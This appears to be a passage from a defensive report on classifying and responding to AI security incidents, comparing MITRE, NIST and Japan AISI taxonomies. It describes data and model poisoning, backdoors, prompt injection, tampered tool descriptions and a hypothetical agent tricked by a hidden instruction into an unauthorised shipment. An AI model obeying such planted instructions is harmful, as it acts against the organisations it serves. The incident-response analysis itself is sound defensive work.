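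Categories based on attackers' goals can also change. In April 2026, MITRE ATT&CK split the tactic "Defense Evasion" into "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment" (*Updates*, 2026). Anyone comparing counts from before and after the split has to reclassify the old cases or merge the new categories. Impact is probably the safest basis for long-term statistics, because victims can often report it without knowing how the attack worked.

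### Starting with what staff can see

Responders should generally record the symptom and component first and add the cause and intent later, because they can often observe the first two directly but nearly always have to infer the others.

MITRE's research on ordinary intrusions supports this order. *Context to Confidence* (Cunningham and Feffer, 2026) defines an ambiguous technique as one whose observable characteristics aren't enough to determine intent. For example, an administrator and an intruder may run the same command. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Context to Determine Intent* names three kinds of context that can help: information from outside the organisation, the chain of events around the action, and details of the action itself. Collecting this context takes time and requires good logs.

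Attacks on AI systems have the same problem. An email provider records the same click whether a spammer marks his own advertisement as legitimate or a confused customer does. Only the wider pattern, such as hundreds of new accounts marking the same sender as legitimate, suggests that somebody planned it.

Early decisions also depend less on intent than people might expect. In the case of the downloaded model, staff can see that the filter is marking scam emails as legitimate and letting them through, and that these emails share an odd phrase. That is enough for them to restore the old filter, block the phrase and keep a copy of the suspect model. All three steps would still make sense if the model's publisher had uploaded a faulty experiment by accident. Kressel and colleagues similarly note that accidental threats may have consequences like those of attacks.

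However, this order won't suit every case. A component can be as hard to identify as a cause when the only evidence is junk mail in the inbox. A backdoor may produce no symptom until someone uses the trigger. If the repository warned its users that the model was malicious, the provider would learn the technique before it saw anything wrong. An incident form should therefore let staff fill in whichever fields they can and mark the others "unknown".

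### When intent matters

Police and prosecutors do need to know the intent, because many offences require proof of it. A company that had downloaded PoisonGPT would have had to remove the model whether researchers or criminals had made it. But the researchers who made it intended to expose a weakness in the supply chain, while a criminal would have gone on to exploit the false information.

Intent can also help to identify the attacker. ENISA's list of possible attackers includes criminals who want money, states that gather intelligence, competitors, activists and a company's own staff. ENISA also notes that insiders may corrupt a dataset by accident, so confirming who was responsible doesn't establish the motive.

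A more immediate reason for responders to think about intent is that it helps them predict what the attacker will do next. MITRE D3FEND's *AI Supply Chain Compromise* describes such a compromise as a way to gain initial access, and adds that the attacker sometimes needs further access to complete the attack. If the attacker only wants scam emails delivered, staff should watch the mail. If he wants a way into the company, they should watch the network, and might even delay disconnecting the model, because a sudden shutdown could warn him to hide his other ways in.

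This is a good reason to form a theory about intent early, but not to make intent the main heading. ATLAS's tactics offer a compromise, because the purpose of one step is often easier to infer than the attacker's final goal. Staff who find a backdoor can predict that someone will try to trigger it, even if they don't know who planted it or why. They can record that prediction as a hypothesis and revise it later.

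Some official definitions require staff to infer intent. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) asks organisations to set clear indicators and criteria for control incidents in advance, but its definition excludes actions that an adversary directed. Organisations may therefore have to open a case as a control incident and reclassify it weeks later if they find that an adversary was responsible.

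### Recording several criteria side by side

Most of these conflicts arise because a hierarchy forces people to answer one question before the others. Faceted classification avoids this by treating each criterion as a separate field, or facet, and letting people fill in the fields in any order. Online shops do the same when they let customers filter shoes by size, colour and price without deciding which matters most.

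The provider's record might develop like this:

| Facet | First day | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom | Scam emails pass the filter | Scam emails with one phrase pass the filter |
| Component | Model, suspected | Model, confirmed |
| Route in | Unknown | Download from a public repository |
| Life-cycle stage | Unknown | Before deployment |
| Technique | Unknown | Backdoor in the weights; no malware found |
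| Cause | Unknown | Deliberate |
| Attacker's goal | Unknown | Integrity violation, probable |

Nobody has to move the case to a different class as the investigation proceeds. A responder can search for other incidents involving models, a lawyer can search for deliberate ones, and both will find this case.

Facets also need fewer terms. Separate lists of J-AISI's four surfaces, its twelve attack types and NIST's four goals need 4 + 12 + 4 = 20 terms, while a hierarchy with an entry for every combination would need 4 × 12 × 4 = 192. Many of those combinations would never occur, but the designer of a hierarchy has to work out which ones to include.

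Several official schemes already use facets in part. ENISA gives an impact and an asset for each threat, and J-AISI lists impacts separately from attacks. In the SAFE-AI framework, Kressel and colleagues go further by matching threats and concerns based on ATLAS to four elements of a system (its environment, software platform, model and data) and then to security controls. They found that the guidance for a single control often differs between elements, which is a reason to record the component even when staff already know the technique.

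A separate field can also capture what technique labels miss. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports that attackers are using AI agents to automate intrusions in the United States. According to CISA, these tools increase the speed and scale of attacks without changing the attackers' techniques or the vulnerabilities they target. Two incidents with identical technique labels could therefore leave responders with very different amounts of time. A field for speed or degree of automation would record this difference without changing the list of techniques.

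The main drawback is that the provider's staff have seven fields to complete instead of one. Volunteers at the AI Incident Database often leave optional fields blank, so the provider's staff are likely to do the same. The missing answers won't be random, since staff will probably fill in more fields for serious cases than for minor ones.

Consistency is also harder to achieve. If two analysts agree on any one field 90% of the time, and their disagreements are independent, they will agree on all seven fields in only 0.9⁷, or about 48%, of cases. This comparison slightly understates the consistency of facets, because two records that differ in one field still match in the other six, whereas a disagreement near the top of a hierarchy can put the same case in entirely different branches. But 90% may be too high for a field such as technique. *Study survey*, from the German university FAU, asks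 practitioners to match real observations to ATT&CK techniques to measure how consistently they do it.

Independent fields also allow combinations that make no sense, such as an accidental cause with a deliberate goal. Software can reject the obvious ones, but someone has to write the rules and update them whenever a field's options change.

A company can reduce these problems by requiring only the symptom and the suspected component when staff open a case, and accepting "unknown" for the component. One trained analyst could then complete the other fields when the case closes. This would leave less work for the people handling the emergency and make the records more consistent, but statisticians would wait longer for the data, and cases that nobody formally closes would stay incomplete.

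## Setting how fine the classes should be

Whoever designs an incident record has to decide how many classes each field offers, whether the record has one field or seven. The first edition of J-AISI's scheme has 11 types of attack, while NIST's index has 23 identifiers for much the same attacks. Kiribuchi and colleagues published a crosswalk, a table that matches the classes of one scheme to those of the other. With it, a reader can check how incident counts change when a company moves between a coarse scheme and a fine one.

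### Converting counts between the two schemes

| J-AISI type (first edition) | Matching NIST identifiers |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection | .015, .018, .027, .035, .036, .039 |
| Data poisoning | .012, .013, .021, .023, .024 |
| Training data-related information gathering | .032, .033, .034, .038 |
| Model poisoning | .011, .026, .051 |
| Evasion | .022, .025 |
| Model extraction | .031 |
| Rowhammer | .031 |
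| Energy-latency | .014 |
| Prompt stealing | .038 |
| Code injection | None |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | None |

Converting NIST identifiers to J-AISI types is mostly easy, because 20 of the 23 identifiers map to exactly one type. Two others (.031 and .038) map to two types each, and .037, "training data attacks", doesn't appear in the crosswalk. In the other direction, only four of the eleven J-AISI types map to a single NIST identifier. Five map to between two and six identifiers, and two map to none.

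In an invented example, a company has recorded 30 cases of data poisoning under NIST's identifiers: 12 under .013, eight under .024 (targeted poisoning), seven under the two backdoor entries and three under .012. If it converts them to J-AISI's single label, "data poisoning", the total is still 30, but the records no longer show that seven cases involved backdoors, which a trigger could still activate. A company that started with 30 cases under J-AISI's label can't produce the NIST figures without reopening its files. It could assign six cases to each of the five identifiers, but it would have no evidence for that split.

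Even the easy direction, from NIST to J-AISI, can produce wrong totals because one attack can have two NIST identifiers. The email that tells an assistant to forward private messages belongs under both .015 and .039, and both match J-AISI's prompt injection. Adding up the NIST counts would count that email twice, so companies should convert individual cases before counting them.

J-AISI's scheme is sometimes finer than NIST's. NIST's reconstruction entry (.032) matches three J-AISI subtypes: attribute inference, which deduces a sensitive fact about someone in the training data; model inversion, which produces a typical example of a category; and data reconstruction, which recovers particular training examples. All three belong to the same main type, so the difference doesn't change the count of main types. But a hospital deciding which patients to warn would want to know whether the attacker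 had recovered their scans or only a composite image.

Some matches are also misleading. The crosswalk pairs Rowhammer with model extraction, which makes sense when the attacker uses it to steal a model's weights. But Kiribuchi and colleagues also list Rowhammer attacks that make a model malfunction, and conversion would label these as model extraction too. Cases of code injection and adversarial fine-tuning have no match and would be left out, so a company that converted its records to NIST's scheme might seem to have had fewer incidents. A converted report needs a line for these unmatched cases.

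### When to split a class

For incident response, a designer should split a class when its parts require different actions and staff can tell the parts apart before having to act. An example with invented costs shows why both conditions matter.

A company discovers that it has loaded a tampered model file. As with the downloaded spam filter, altered weights call only for a new model, while hidden code also means examining every machine that loaded the file. Assume the following:

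- 80% of tampered files have only altered weights, and 20% contain hidden code.
- Replacing the model costs $10,000. Replacing it and examining the machines costs $60,000.
- If staff only replace the model when there was hidden code, the total cost is $310,000, because the malware stays on the machines.
- Scanning the file costs $5,000. The scan misses 10% of hidden code and gives a false alarm for 5% of the other files.

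With a single class, "tampered model file", staff must respond to every case in the same way. Always examining the machines costs $60,000. Always just replacing the model costs 0.8 × $10,000 + 0.2 × $310,000 = $70,000 on average, so examining the machines is cheaper.

With two classes, staff scan the file and choose between two responses:

| Part of the expected cost | Calculation | Cost per case |
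|---|---|---|
| The right response every time | 0.8 × $10,000 + 0.2 × $60,000 | $20,000 |
| Diagnosis | One scan | $5,000 |
| Missed code | 0.2 × 0.10 × ($310,000 − $60,000) | $5,000 |
| False alarms | 0.8 × 0.05 × ($60,000 − $10,000) | $2,000 |
| Total | | $32,000 |

The split saves $28,000 per case. More generally, it pays if

S > T + D + M,

where S is the expected cost of the best shared response, T the cost if staff always chose the right tailored response, D the cost of diagnosis, and M the expected cost of misdiagnosis. If both parts call for the same action, S equals T and a split can only add costs.

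Delay increases D. Suppose the scan takes a week, and the malware, if present, does another $200,000 of damage in that time. That adds 0.2 × $200,000 = $40,000 to the average cost per case, bringing the two-class approach to $72,000. Staff would do better to assume the worst, examine the machines immediately and record the finer class when the scan comes back.

The result also depends on the cost of a mistake, which companies seldom know. If a case of missed malware cost $100,000 in total instead of $310,000, always replacing the model would cost $28,000 on average and the split $27,800. A saving of $200 per case would hardly pay for writing a second procedure and training people to use it. Even with the original saving of $28,000 per case, a company that spent $140,000 on procedures and training would need five cases to recover it. A government scheme can justify finer classes than a single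 company could, since thousands of organisations may share the cost of writing the guidance.

Neither official scheme follows this rule throughout. NIST separates black-box evasion from other evasion by what the attacker knows about the model. Responders can rarely find that out and would block the same inputs anyway, so J-AISI's single evasion class suits them better. But J-AISI also puts direct and indirect prompt injection in one class, and NIST's split is more useful there. Staff should check the user's account after a direct injection, but look for the web page or document that contained the instructions after an indirect one. A log of what the model read will often show which type occurred.

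*Agents of Chaos* uses a splitting rule designed for cataloguing attacks. It separates two attacks if their mechanism or attack surface differs materially, or if other differences, such as in access or delivery, create a different attack process. A different objective or impact isn't enough. Under this rule, a file that misleads an agent with text and a file that runs malicious code are different attacks, which fits the example above. But the same instruction can count as one attack whether it arrives by web page or email, even though staff would have to clean up in different places. Recording the route in a separate field would solve that without adding a class.

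### Too coarse, too fine and "other"

If a class is too coarse, incidents that need different responses tend to get the same one. If a company's procedure for "prompt injection" is to suspend the user's account, it would stop a user who was attacking the company's chatbot. But in an indirect injection, where the attack is hidden in a document the chatbot reads, the company would suspend the victim and leave the malicious document in place.

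Classes that are too fine cause disagreement. Even researchers with time to read each source disagree about where one attack ends and another begins. The two coders for *Agents of Chaos* had only 164 of 367 attack records in common before they reconciled their lists. Staff handling an incident have less time and less evidence, so if they have to choose among five kinds of data poisoning, they may pick the first plausible entry, or "other".

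A rising number of "other" cases can be a sign that a classification scheme needs revision. The response team at the Slovak Ministry of Finance treats it as one, and puts every incident that fits no other category there. ENISA's *A good practice guide of using taxonomies in incident prevention and detection* (2016) gives similar advice but adds the condition that the additional cases be of the same type, which matters because unrelated cases don't form a class. The category's share of all cases is also worth tracking, because the raw number will rise whenever incidents in general do.

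ENISA's advice covers fields called "Other" or "Unknown", but the two should be separate. Staff should use "Other" when they know what happened but no class fits, and "Unknown" when they don't know what happened. Incidents marked "Other" may show that the scheme needs a new class. If staff mark more incidents "Unknown", the company may need better logs, or its classes may depend on facts that staff can't find out. Adding finer classes would make that worse.

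Sidhu and colleagues leave open whether exclusive and exhaustive classes can also be informative. Any list becomes exhaustive once it includes "other". A scheme with only two classes, "prompt injection" and "everything else", would be both exclusive and exhaustive but give a responder almost no information. Finer classes can also be exclusive in principle, but each additional division requires another fact about the incident, and those facts are often missing.

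A partial answer, then, is to let staff stop at whatever level the evidence supports. They could record "prompt injection" on the first day and add "indirect" once they find the document. Every incident would fit exactly one broad class and would get a finer one only when there was enough evidence. Sidhu and colleagues also describe a taxonomy of failures in which each label is marked "known" or "potential". Such a marker would let staff propose a fine class early without presenting it as a finding.

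Organisations can share the same broad classes and add their own finer ones. The NIS Cooperation Group's *Cybersecurity Incident Taxonomy*, which EU countries use for sharing incident information, allows individual sectors to use more specific taxonomies alongside it. A bank and a hospital could then divide "data leak" differently and still combine their totals. This works only if every fine class belongs to exactly one broad class. NIST's index doesn't meet this condition because it lists some identifiers under several goals.

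### Revising classes without losing the past

Any taxonomy of AI attacks will need revision. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a scheme based on the technology that preceded transformers, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". But continual revision makes it hard to compare one year with the next.

Merging classes does less damage to statistics than splitting them. An analyst can keep a series going by adding up the old counts after a merger or the new counts after a split. But after a split, sorting the old cases into the new classes requires going back to the records. Companies should therefore keep the evidence behind each label, such as the suspicious file or the text of the prompt, as well as the label itself.

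MITRE ATT&CK has a well-developed system for such changes. MITRE "revokes" an entry when another replaces it, and names the replacement. For example, in the April 2026 release, it revoked "Default Credentials" in the catalogue for industrial systems and directed users to "Insecure Credentials: Default Credentials". It "deprecates" an entry that it retires without a replacement. Each release also comes with a machine-readable list of changes.

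Retired entries can come back. In October 2026, MITRE ATT&CK restored a technique for mobile phones that had last appeared in version 11, nine versions earlier. If MITRE had reassigned that technique's identifier, old and new reports would have used the same identifier for two different techniques.

Even MITRE's changes can mislead people who look only at identifiers. Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* shows that when MITRE split "Defense Evasion" into "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment", Stealth kept the old identifier, TA0005. Reports tagged TA0005 before the split may describe attackers who disabled security software, but later ones should cover only attackers who hid from it. A chart of TA0005 over time could therefore show a fall in April 2026 even if attackers' behavior hadn't changed. Giving each half a new identifier would have been safer,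 though MITRE did publish a crosswalk for the techniques that changed.

Users also have to update their own tools. Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19* says that customers who create or edit a detection rule in its security software can now choose only the new categories, so they have to find and remap rules that used the old category. SCYTHE, another security company, suggested setting aside an hour or two in the first week to update coverage maps and related checks. That seems manageable once, but it doesn't include reclassifying past incidents, and a scheme that changed its main classes every year would soon frustrate its users.

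A less obvious problem is that counts may not be comparable between editions. Japan AISI widened classes J and K in the second edition but kept their letters, so a count of K covers only Rowhammer in 2025 but all side-channel attacks in 2026. Some attacks also moved from H (prompt injection) to the new class L (knowledge poisoning), so the count for H could fall even if attackers changed nothing.

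For impacts, J-AISI instead replaced the numbers with Greek letters and printed the old and new lists together. This is less convenient, but nobody will confuse "impact 5" with "impact φ". In either case, recording the edition with the label would prevent most mistakes. ENISA recommended a central repository of taxonomies and all their versions, which would let people look up what a label meant when somebody applied it.

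The letters have one advantage over NIST's identifiers, in that they carry no meaning. J-AISI could rearrange its attacks under four surfaces without changing any letters. NIST's identifiers begin with a code for the attacker's goal, so if NIST moved a class to another goal, it would have to change the identifier or leave it misleading.

If a new edition breaks a series of counts, staff can help repair it by classifying every case under both editions for a time. Suppose they do this for three months, and 40 cases count as prompt injection under the old edition. If ten of those count as knowledge poisoning under the new one, an analyst can estimate that about a quarter of earlier prompt injection cases would also have been reclassified. The estimate is rough, and it will be wrong if attackers' habits had changed before the three months began.

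Designers can also avoid some of this work by starting from a scheme that people already use. According to the RSIT Working Group's *Reference Security Incident Taxonomy Task Force*, European response teams wanted a "fixed reference" for naming incidents and adopted an existing taxonomy unchanged as version 1. Teams that already used it had nothing to convert. But a reference for AI attacks can't stay fixed for long, and agents are already making the existing classes harder to apply.

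### Do agents need new classes?

An attack on an agent often passes through several parts of the system. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) gives the example of a malicious document that enters from outside, changes the agent's reasoning, stays in its memory and later triggers an unauthorised action. NIST's 2025 edition, by Vassilev and colleagues, has a section on agents but no identifier for attacks on them.

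MITRE has responded mainly by adding classes. It worked with Zenity, a company that secures agents, on the first 14 techniques and sub-techniques for agents in ATLAS. The October 2025 release of ATLAS includes "AI Agent Context Poisoning", with separate entries for an agent's memory and for a single conversation thread. The same release added a field that records the evidence for each technique as "feasible" (shown in research), "demonstrated" (shown on a realistic system) or "realized" (used in a real attack). When criminals start using a technique from a research paper, MITRE can update this field without changing the class.

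Proposals from 2026 differ in how finely they divide threats. *A Security Analysis of Long-Horizon Agentic AI Systems* sorts them into five groups based on a mix of entry points, ways of spreading and affected components. The groups are easy to remember, but an attack that enters through a document and spreads between agents could fit more than one. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* instead describes each threat by the part of the system where it appears, the trust boundary it crosses and the security property it violates. *Agents of Chaos* combines the two approaches, and its fields include where the attacker inserts something and what activates it.

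The insertion and activation fields add information that responders need. Among the 284 attacks in *Agents of Chaos*, 28 involve outside content that takes effect as soon as the agent processes it, while ten involve something written to memory that takes effect when the agent later recalls it. The two can begin with the same text on the same web page, but only in the second do staff also have to clean the memory. (These figures count attacks in the literature, so they don't show how common each kind is in practice.)

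Properties that can change during an incident are generally better recorded in fields than used to define classes. For example, an injected instruction may affect one agent on Monday and five by Wednesday. If "multi-agent attack" is a class, staff have to reclassify the case, whereas with a field for spread they only have to update it. Persistence also fits better in a field, since staff may discover a copy in memory days after finding the original. The way the attack works usually stays the same, so it is a better basis for a class.

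Tampering with tools is probably the best candidate for a new class. Agents choose tools partly by reading their descriptions, and an attacker can put instructions in a description without changing any code. Staff then need to disable the tool and find every agent that uses it, but J-AISI's scheme would treat this as prompt injection, which might lead them to search emails and documents instead. They can often recognise the problem by comparing the description with an earlier copy, so this class meets both conditions of the splitting rule. However, some malicious tools appear harmless during inspection and change after deployment, so a clean result from last month is weak evidence that a tool is safe now.

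For many other kinds of attack on agents, it is too early to say whether separate classes would help responders, because few studies describe how to recover from them. Of the 452 safeguards in *Agents of Chaos*, 14 repair a compromised system and two support recovery after an incident. Responders may know of remedies that researchers haven't written up, such as wiping an agent's memory and starting again. But if that is the remedy for three different attacks, one class with a few fields would serve responders as well as three classes.

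## From a class label to a response

Once staff have chosen a class for an incident, they still have to decide what to switch off, what to save and what to restore. NIST's taxonomy lists defences against each attack and J-AISI's catalogue lists impacts, but neither contains instructions for these decisions. NIST's general incident guide covers the decisions but doesn't go into particular AI attacks, and J-AISI's framework for AI incidents doesn't use the institute's own attack classes. Organisations therefore have to write most of their own instructions for responding to each class.

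### The steps in NIST's incident guide

SP 800-61r3 (Nelson et al.) organizes incident handling under the Detect, Respond and Recover functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a widely used list of security outcomes. The table shows the main steps, with the poisoned spam filter as an example.

| Step | What the responder must know | For the spam filter |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Whether an incident has happened, and how urgent it is | Is more junk than usual getting through? |
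| Categorisation | The type of incident | Poisoned data, a new spelling or a bad update? |
| Analysis | The order of events, the assets involved and the root cause | When did the false marks begin, and which accounts made them? |
| Evidence | What to collect, and how long to keep it | Training data, old and new filters, account logs |
| Magnitude | What else the incident affects | Did any other model learn from the same marks? |
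| Containment | What would stop the incident from spreading | Should the weekly retraining stop? |
| Eradication | What would let the attacker continue or return | False marks, the spammer's accounts, unchecked user input |
| Recovery | Which backup is clean | Which filter predates the first false mark? |

A class label matters most when responders categorise and contain an incident. Nelson and colleagues recommend sorting incidents by type, such as data breach, ransomware, account takeover or denial of service. They add that criteria set in advance may help staff choose containment measures faster. These criteria could include the type of incident and how long the measure has to last, since an emergency workaround may be acceptable for a few hours but not for two weeks. A company could add "data poisoning" to its list of types, but it would have to write the matching procedure itself.

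This gap is deliberate. Nelson and colleagues explain that the details of incident response change so often, and vary so much between organisations, that NIST can no longer keep them current in a single static publication. They suggest that organisations write playbooks, which set out steps for particular situations, for the most common types of incident. They cite the general playbooks that CISA published in 2021 as examples.

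Recovery shows why general advice isn't enough for AI. Nelson and colleagues recommend checking backups for signs of compromise before using them. On an ordinary server, staff would look for malware or corrupted files, but a poisoned spam filter contains neither, because the provider's own training program produced it normally. Staff can find a clean backup only if they know when the false marks began, which the label "data poisoning" would prompt them to check. If the spammer started six weeks ago and the provider keeps the last four weekly versions, every backup is poisoned, and the provider has to remove the marks and retrain.

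Staff also have to choose between recovering quickly and learning more about the attacker. Some organisations redirect an attacker to a sandbox, an isolated environment where they can watch what he does. Nelson and colleagues advise discussing this with lawyers first, and warn that the attacker could use the delay to compromise other systems. A safer option for the email provider is to keep accepting the spammer's marks but leave them out of the training data, at least until he notices that they have stopped working.

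### Working back from the damage

Staff often see the damage before they know the cause, so they might try to use Japan AISI's list of impacts for diagnosis. Kiribuchi and colleagues' paper on the first edition includes a table for looking up attacks by impact, but the detailed tables in the second edition list impacts by attack, so a responder has to read them in reverse. Reversing them for all fifteen impacts gives the following result.

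| Possible attack types | Impacts |
|---|---|
| One | Output information leakage; internal data corruption; task abandonment; failure of unlearning; unintended refusal |
| Two | Leakage of the model, application information or reference information; interpretability malfunction; safeguard bypass; system compromise; computational waste |
| Three | Input information leakage |
| Six | Training data leakage; model malfunction |

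To get a rough idea of how much an impact narrows the search, suppose that all 34 links between attacks and impacts are equally likely. Five links then leave one candidate, 14 leave two, three leave three and 12 leave six. The average is

(5 × 1 + 14 × 2 + 3 × 3 + 12 × 6) / 34 ≈ 3.4

candidates out of twelve. In practice, the list probably helps less than this, because staff are much more likely to notice a malfunctioning model than, say, a failure of unlearning. The impacts with a single candidate are also less conclusive than they look. Each of those five links rests on only one or two papers, so other attacks may well have the same effect without anyone having published it.

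Model malfunction, the hardest case, has six possible causes: data poisoning and model poisoning on the training surface; side-channel attacks on the model surface; and evasion, prompt injection and knowledge poisoning on the input surface.

Staff can rule out some of these before running any tests by comparing their system with the capabilities that Japan AISI lists. For a simple spam filter with no document store or language model, on machines that outsiders can't reach, only data poisoning, model poisoning and evasion remain. A faulty update is also possible, but the catalogue omits it. This is a serious gap for diagnosis, since nearly all the incidents in In-Q-Tel's analysis involved no attacker.

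Japan AISI doesn't suggest responses, so the evidence and actions in the next table are inferences from how each attack works.

| Candidate cause | Distinguishing evidence | First action |
|---|---|---|
| No attack (faulty update or data drift) | Errors begin with a release, or grow slowly as the world changes | Return to the previous version, or retrain on recent data |
| Data poisoning | Errors begin after retraining; the new data contain a suspicious cluster | Stop retraining and restore a version that predates the cluster |
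| Model poisoning | The file doesn't match the trusted copy, or the fault came with a downloaded model or add-on | Take the model or add-on out of use and keep a copy |
| Side-channel (interference with memory) | The stored file is intact, but the running copy behaves differently | Save the memory, then load the model on another machine |
| Evasion | Only certain odd inputs fail, and the model hasn't changed | Block or hold inputs with the same pattern |
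| Prompt injection | The input contains instructions, and the error stops without them | Cut off the source and suspend the system's power to act |
| Knowledge poisoning | The error appears only when the system retrieves a certain document | Remove the document from the search index and keep a copy |

Staff can look for much of this evidence by changing one component at a time:

1. Save the input, any retrieved documents, the settings and, if possible, the contents of the machine's memory.
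2. Run the same input through a fresh copy of the model on another machine. If the error disappears, suspect interference with memory.
3. Run it without the retrieved documents. If the error disappears, read them for instructions or false claims.
4. Run it through the last version that worked. If the error disappears, suspect poisoning or a faulty update. If it remains, suspect evasion or a problem that began earlier.

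Saving the memory has to come first because reloading the model erases any bits that an attacker has flipped. Reloading first would still fix the model, but nobody could then show what had gone wrong.

The tests can also mislead. If an attacker designed an evasive input for the current model, that input could fail against an older model and make the current one look poisoned. Staff need the original input, not just a similar one, because a backdoor may respond only to its exact trigger.

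Many AI systems give different answers to the same input, so staff may miss an error when they test for it. If an error appears in 30% of runs, the probability of missing it in ten runs is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. If it appears in only 5% of runs, that probability is about 60%, and staff would need 59 runs to bring it below 5%. Brennen recommends that organisations have standard procedures for reproducing and verifying AI incidents, and a minimum number of runs would be a sensible addition.

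Staff can act before they finish the diagnosis. Loading an old, clean version on a different machine deals with a faulty update, both kinds of poisoning and interference with memory. Blocking the suspicious input or document deals with most cases of the other three attacks. A team that can do both within an hour can contain most malfunctions before it agrees on a label.

### Observability and controllability

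Whether a team can act that quickly depends on how its system is built. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) addresses this with a framework called the AI Incident Response System (AI-IRS), which uses two properties to assess a system. Observability is how far staff can monitor, in real time, the basis for the system's decisions, its internal state and its data flows. Controllability is how far they can limit the effects of its autonomous behaviour.

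The two properties together give four situations. The examples in the table concern an assistant that reads customers' mail and has started forwarding private messages.

| | Can staff observe it? | Can staff control it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Yes | Yes | Staff find the email that contained the instruction and block only forwarding |
| Limited control | Yes | No | Staff watch the messages leave but have to wait for the supplier to act |
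| Limited observation | No | Yes | Staff can't find the cause, so they shut down the whole assistant |
| Unmanaged | No | No | A customer discovers the leak, and staff can neither explain nor stop it |

The Japan AI Safety Institute links observability to the "Detection and Analysis" stage of incident response and controllability to "Containment, Eradication, and Recovery". It attributes these stages to SP 800-61r3, but they come from the 2012 edition. In SP 800-61r3, Nelson and colleagues place incident analysis under Respond. The framework still holds despite this mistake, but a company following NIST's current guide needs good observability throughout the response, not just at the start.

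Nimura calls the two properties "measurable", but the four situations depend on yes-or-no answers, and most real systems fall somewhere in between. A company could measure observability by how many minutes its staff take to find a faulty component in an exercise, and controllability by how much of the service keeps running after they isolate that component.

The framework's most useful idea is to contain an incident by isolating the smallest possible unit. In conventional incidents, responders isolate a device, network, application or account. An AI system combines models, data and outside services, so it is harder to tell where a problem ends. Suppose someone accidentally adds a file of personal information to the documents that a chatbot searches. If staff can find and remove the file, the chatbot can stay online. If they can't, they may have to shut it down. For an agent, the units include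 each outside service it calls, each of its modules and its ability to write to memory.

A small unit is a good choice only if staff have picked the right one. Let W be the cost of stopping the whole system, N the cost of stopping the suspected part, p the probability that the suspicion is wrong, and L the further loss if it is. Stopping only the part is cheaper when

N + pL < W.

Suppose stopping the whole assistant costs $50,000, stopping one tool costs $5,000, and a wrong guess costs another $300,000. Staff should then stop only the tool if the chance of error is below 15%. Better observability lowers that chance. A company that buys fine-grained controls but lacks equally detailed logs will often have to shut down the whole assistant anyway.

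Staff also need an inventory to go with those logs. The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends recording each system's models, data, libraries and outside services, along with how they depend on one another. This recommendation draws on a G7 proposal for a software bill of materials for AI, a machine-readable list of a system's components. If a downloaded model contains a backdoor, staff could use such lists to find every system that relies on that model. They would still need to monitor those systems, because the lists wouldn't show whether one had started to behave strangely.

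The framework also relies on an "AI as an Incident Judge", an AI system that infers the cause of an incident and chooses the smallest adequate containment measure from a register. In one of J-AISI's scenarios, a company has fine-tuned a model on mislabelled data, and the judge finds the data and restores the model before any person gets involved. This could save a lot of time, but the judge would have to read logs that contain the attacker's text, so an instruction that fooled the first system might fool the judge as well. J-AISI suggests a separate control interface that keeps working during an anomaly. That would preserve the ability to shut the system down, but it wouldn't stop the judge from making a bad decision. Nelson and colleagues are more cautious and recommend letting incident handlers choose containment measures themselves, instead of or in addition to automated ones.

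### The agent that shipped the goods

The Japan AI Safety Institute illustrates the framework with a hypothetical planning agent. Company A developed the AI, company B provides it, and company C uses the agent to plan production and ship goods. The agent reads reports from outside the company. One report contains a hidden instruction, and the agent orders a shipment that nobody authorised.

In the bad version, company C's warehouse line starts up in the middle of the night, and the goods leave before anyone notices. C's investigation stalls for lack of information about the AI. Company A insists that the model is normal, company B says that the command was unexpected, and C's managers go back to human-operated systems. In the good version, an incident-response AI finds the abnormal command in the agent's logs. A policy engine then blocks the shipment while the agent's other work continues.

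The story is short, so it helps to work out what C would need at each point:

1. **The agent reads the report.** C needs a copy of the text, with its source and the time.
2. **The instruction changes the agent's plan.** C needs the plans from before and after, because the difference between them points to the report.
3. **The agent calls the shipping system.** C needs a check that can refuse this call without stopping the agent. This is the last chance to prevent the shipment in software.
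4. **The warehouse moves the goods.** Staff can still stop the line or call the driver, and they don't need to know anything about AI to do it.
5. **Staff contain the incident.** They withdraw the agent's permission to ship and quarantine the report. The agent can go on planning if someone reviews its plans.
6. **Staff preserve the evidence.** They copy the report, the logs and the agent's memory before anyone restarts it.
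7. **Staff remove what is left.** They search the memory and document stores for the instruction and look for other agents that have read the report.
8. **C restores the service.** It discards every plan the agent has made since reading the report, then allows shipping again, at first with human approval.

In J-AISI's catalogue, this is a prompt injection on the input surface. In NIST's taxonomy, it is an indirect prompt injection that violates integrity. Staff could find the report using either label. But they couldn't learn from either one that the most urgent step is to withdraw the agent's permission to ship, because that depends on what this particular agent can do. The impact is also hard to name in J-AISI's terms. "System compromise" is probably the closest, although nobody has broken into the shipping system and the agent was entitled to use it.

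The scenario compares a company that has almost no controls with one whose controls work perfectly. J-AISI gives no evidence about how often a detector would recognise such an instruction. Nimura's slides give a range of 1% to 33% for "prompt injection bypass" in AI agents. Even at 1%, if the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 malicious reports gets through is about 63%.

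A much simpler rule would have prevented the loss in the bad version. If C had required a person to approve any shipment at night, the agent's order would have waited until morning, and nobody would have had to detect anything. But C could then no longer run its warehouse unattended overnight, which is one of the benefits in the good version. For many companies the rule would still be worthwhile, at least until they have tested their detector.

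C might also need the evidence for a dispute about the goods. The Japan AI Safety Institute cites a model law on automated contracting from UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission. Under Article 7, an automated system's action generally counts as the action of whoever uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. Under Article 8, the other party can't rely on an action if they knew or should have known that the user did not reasonably expect it. Where a country has adopted these rules, C would want to show how the order came about. If staff wiped the agent's memory to get it running again, they could destroy the best evidence.

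### Guidance that doesn't start from the attack

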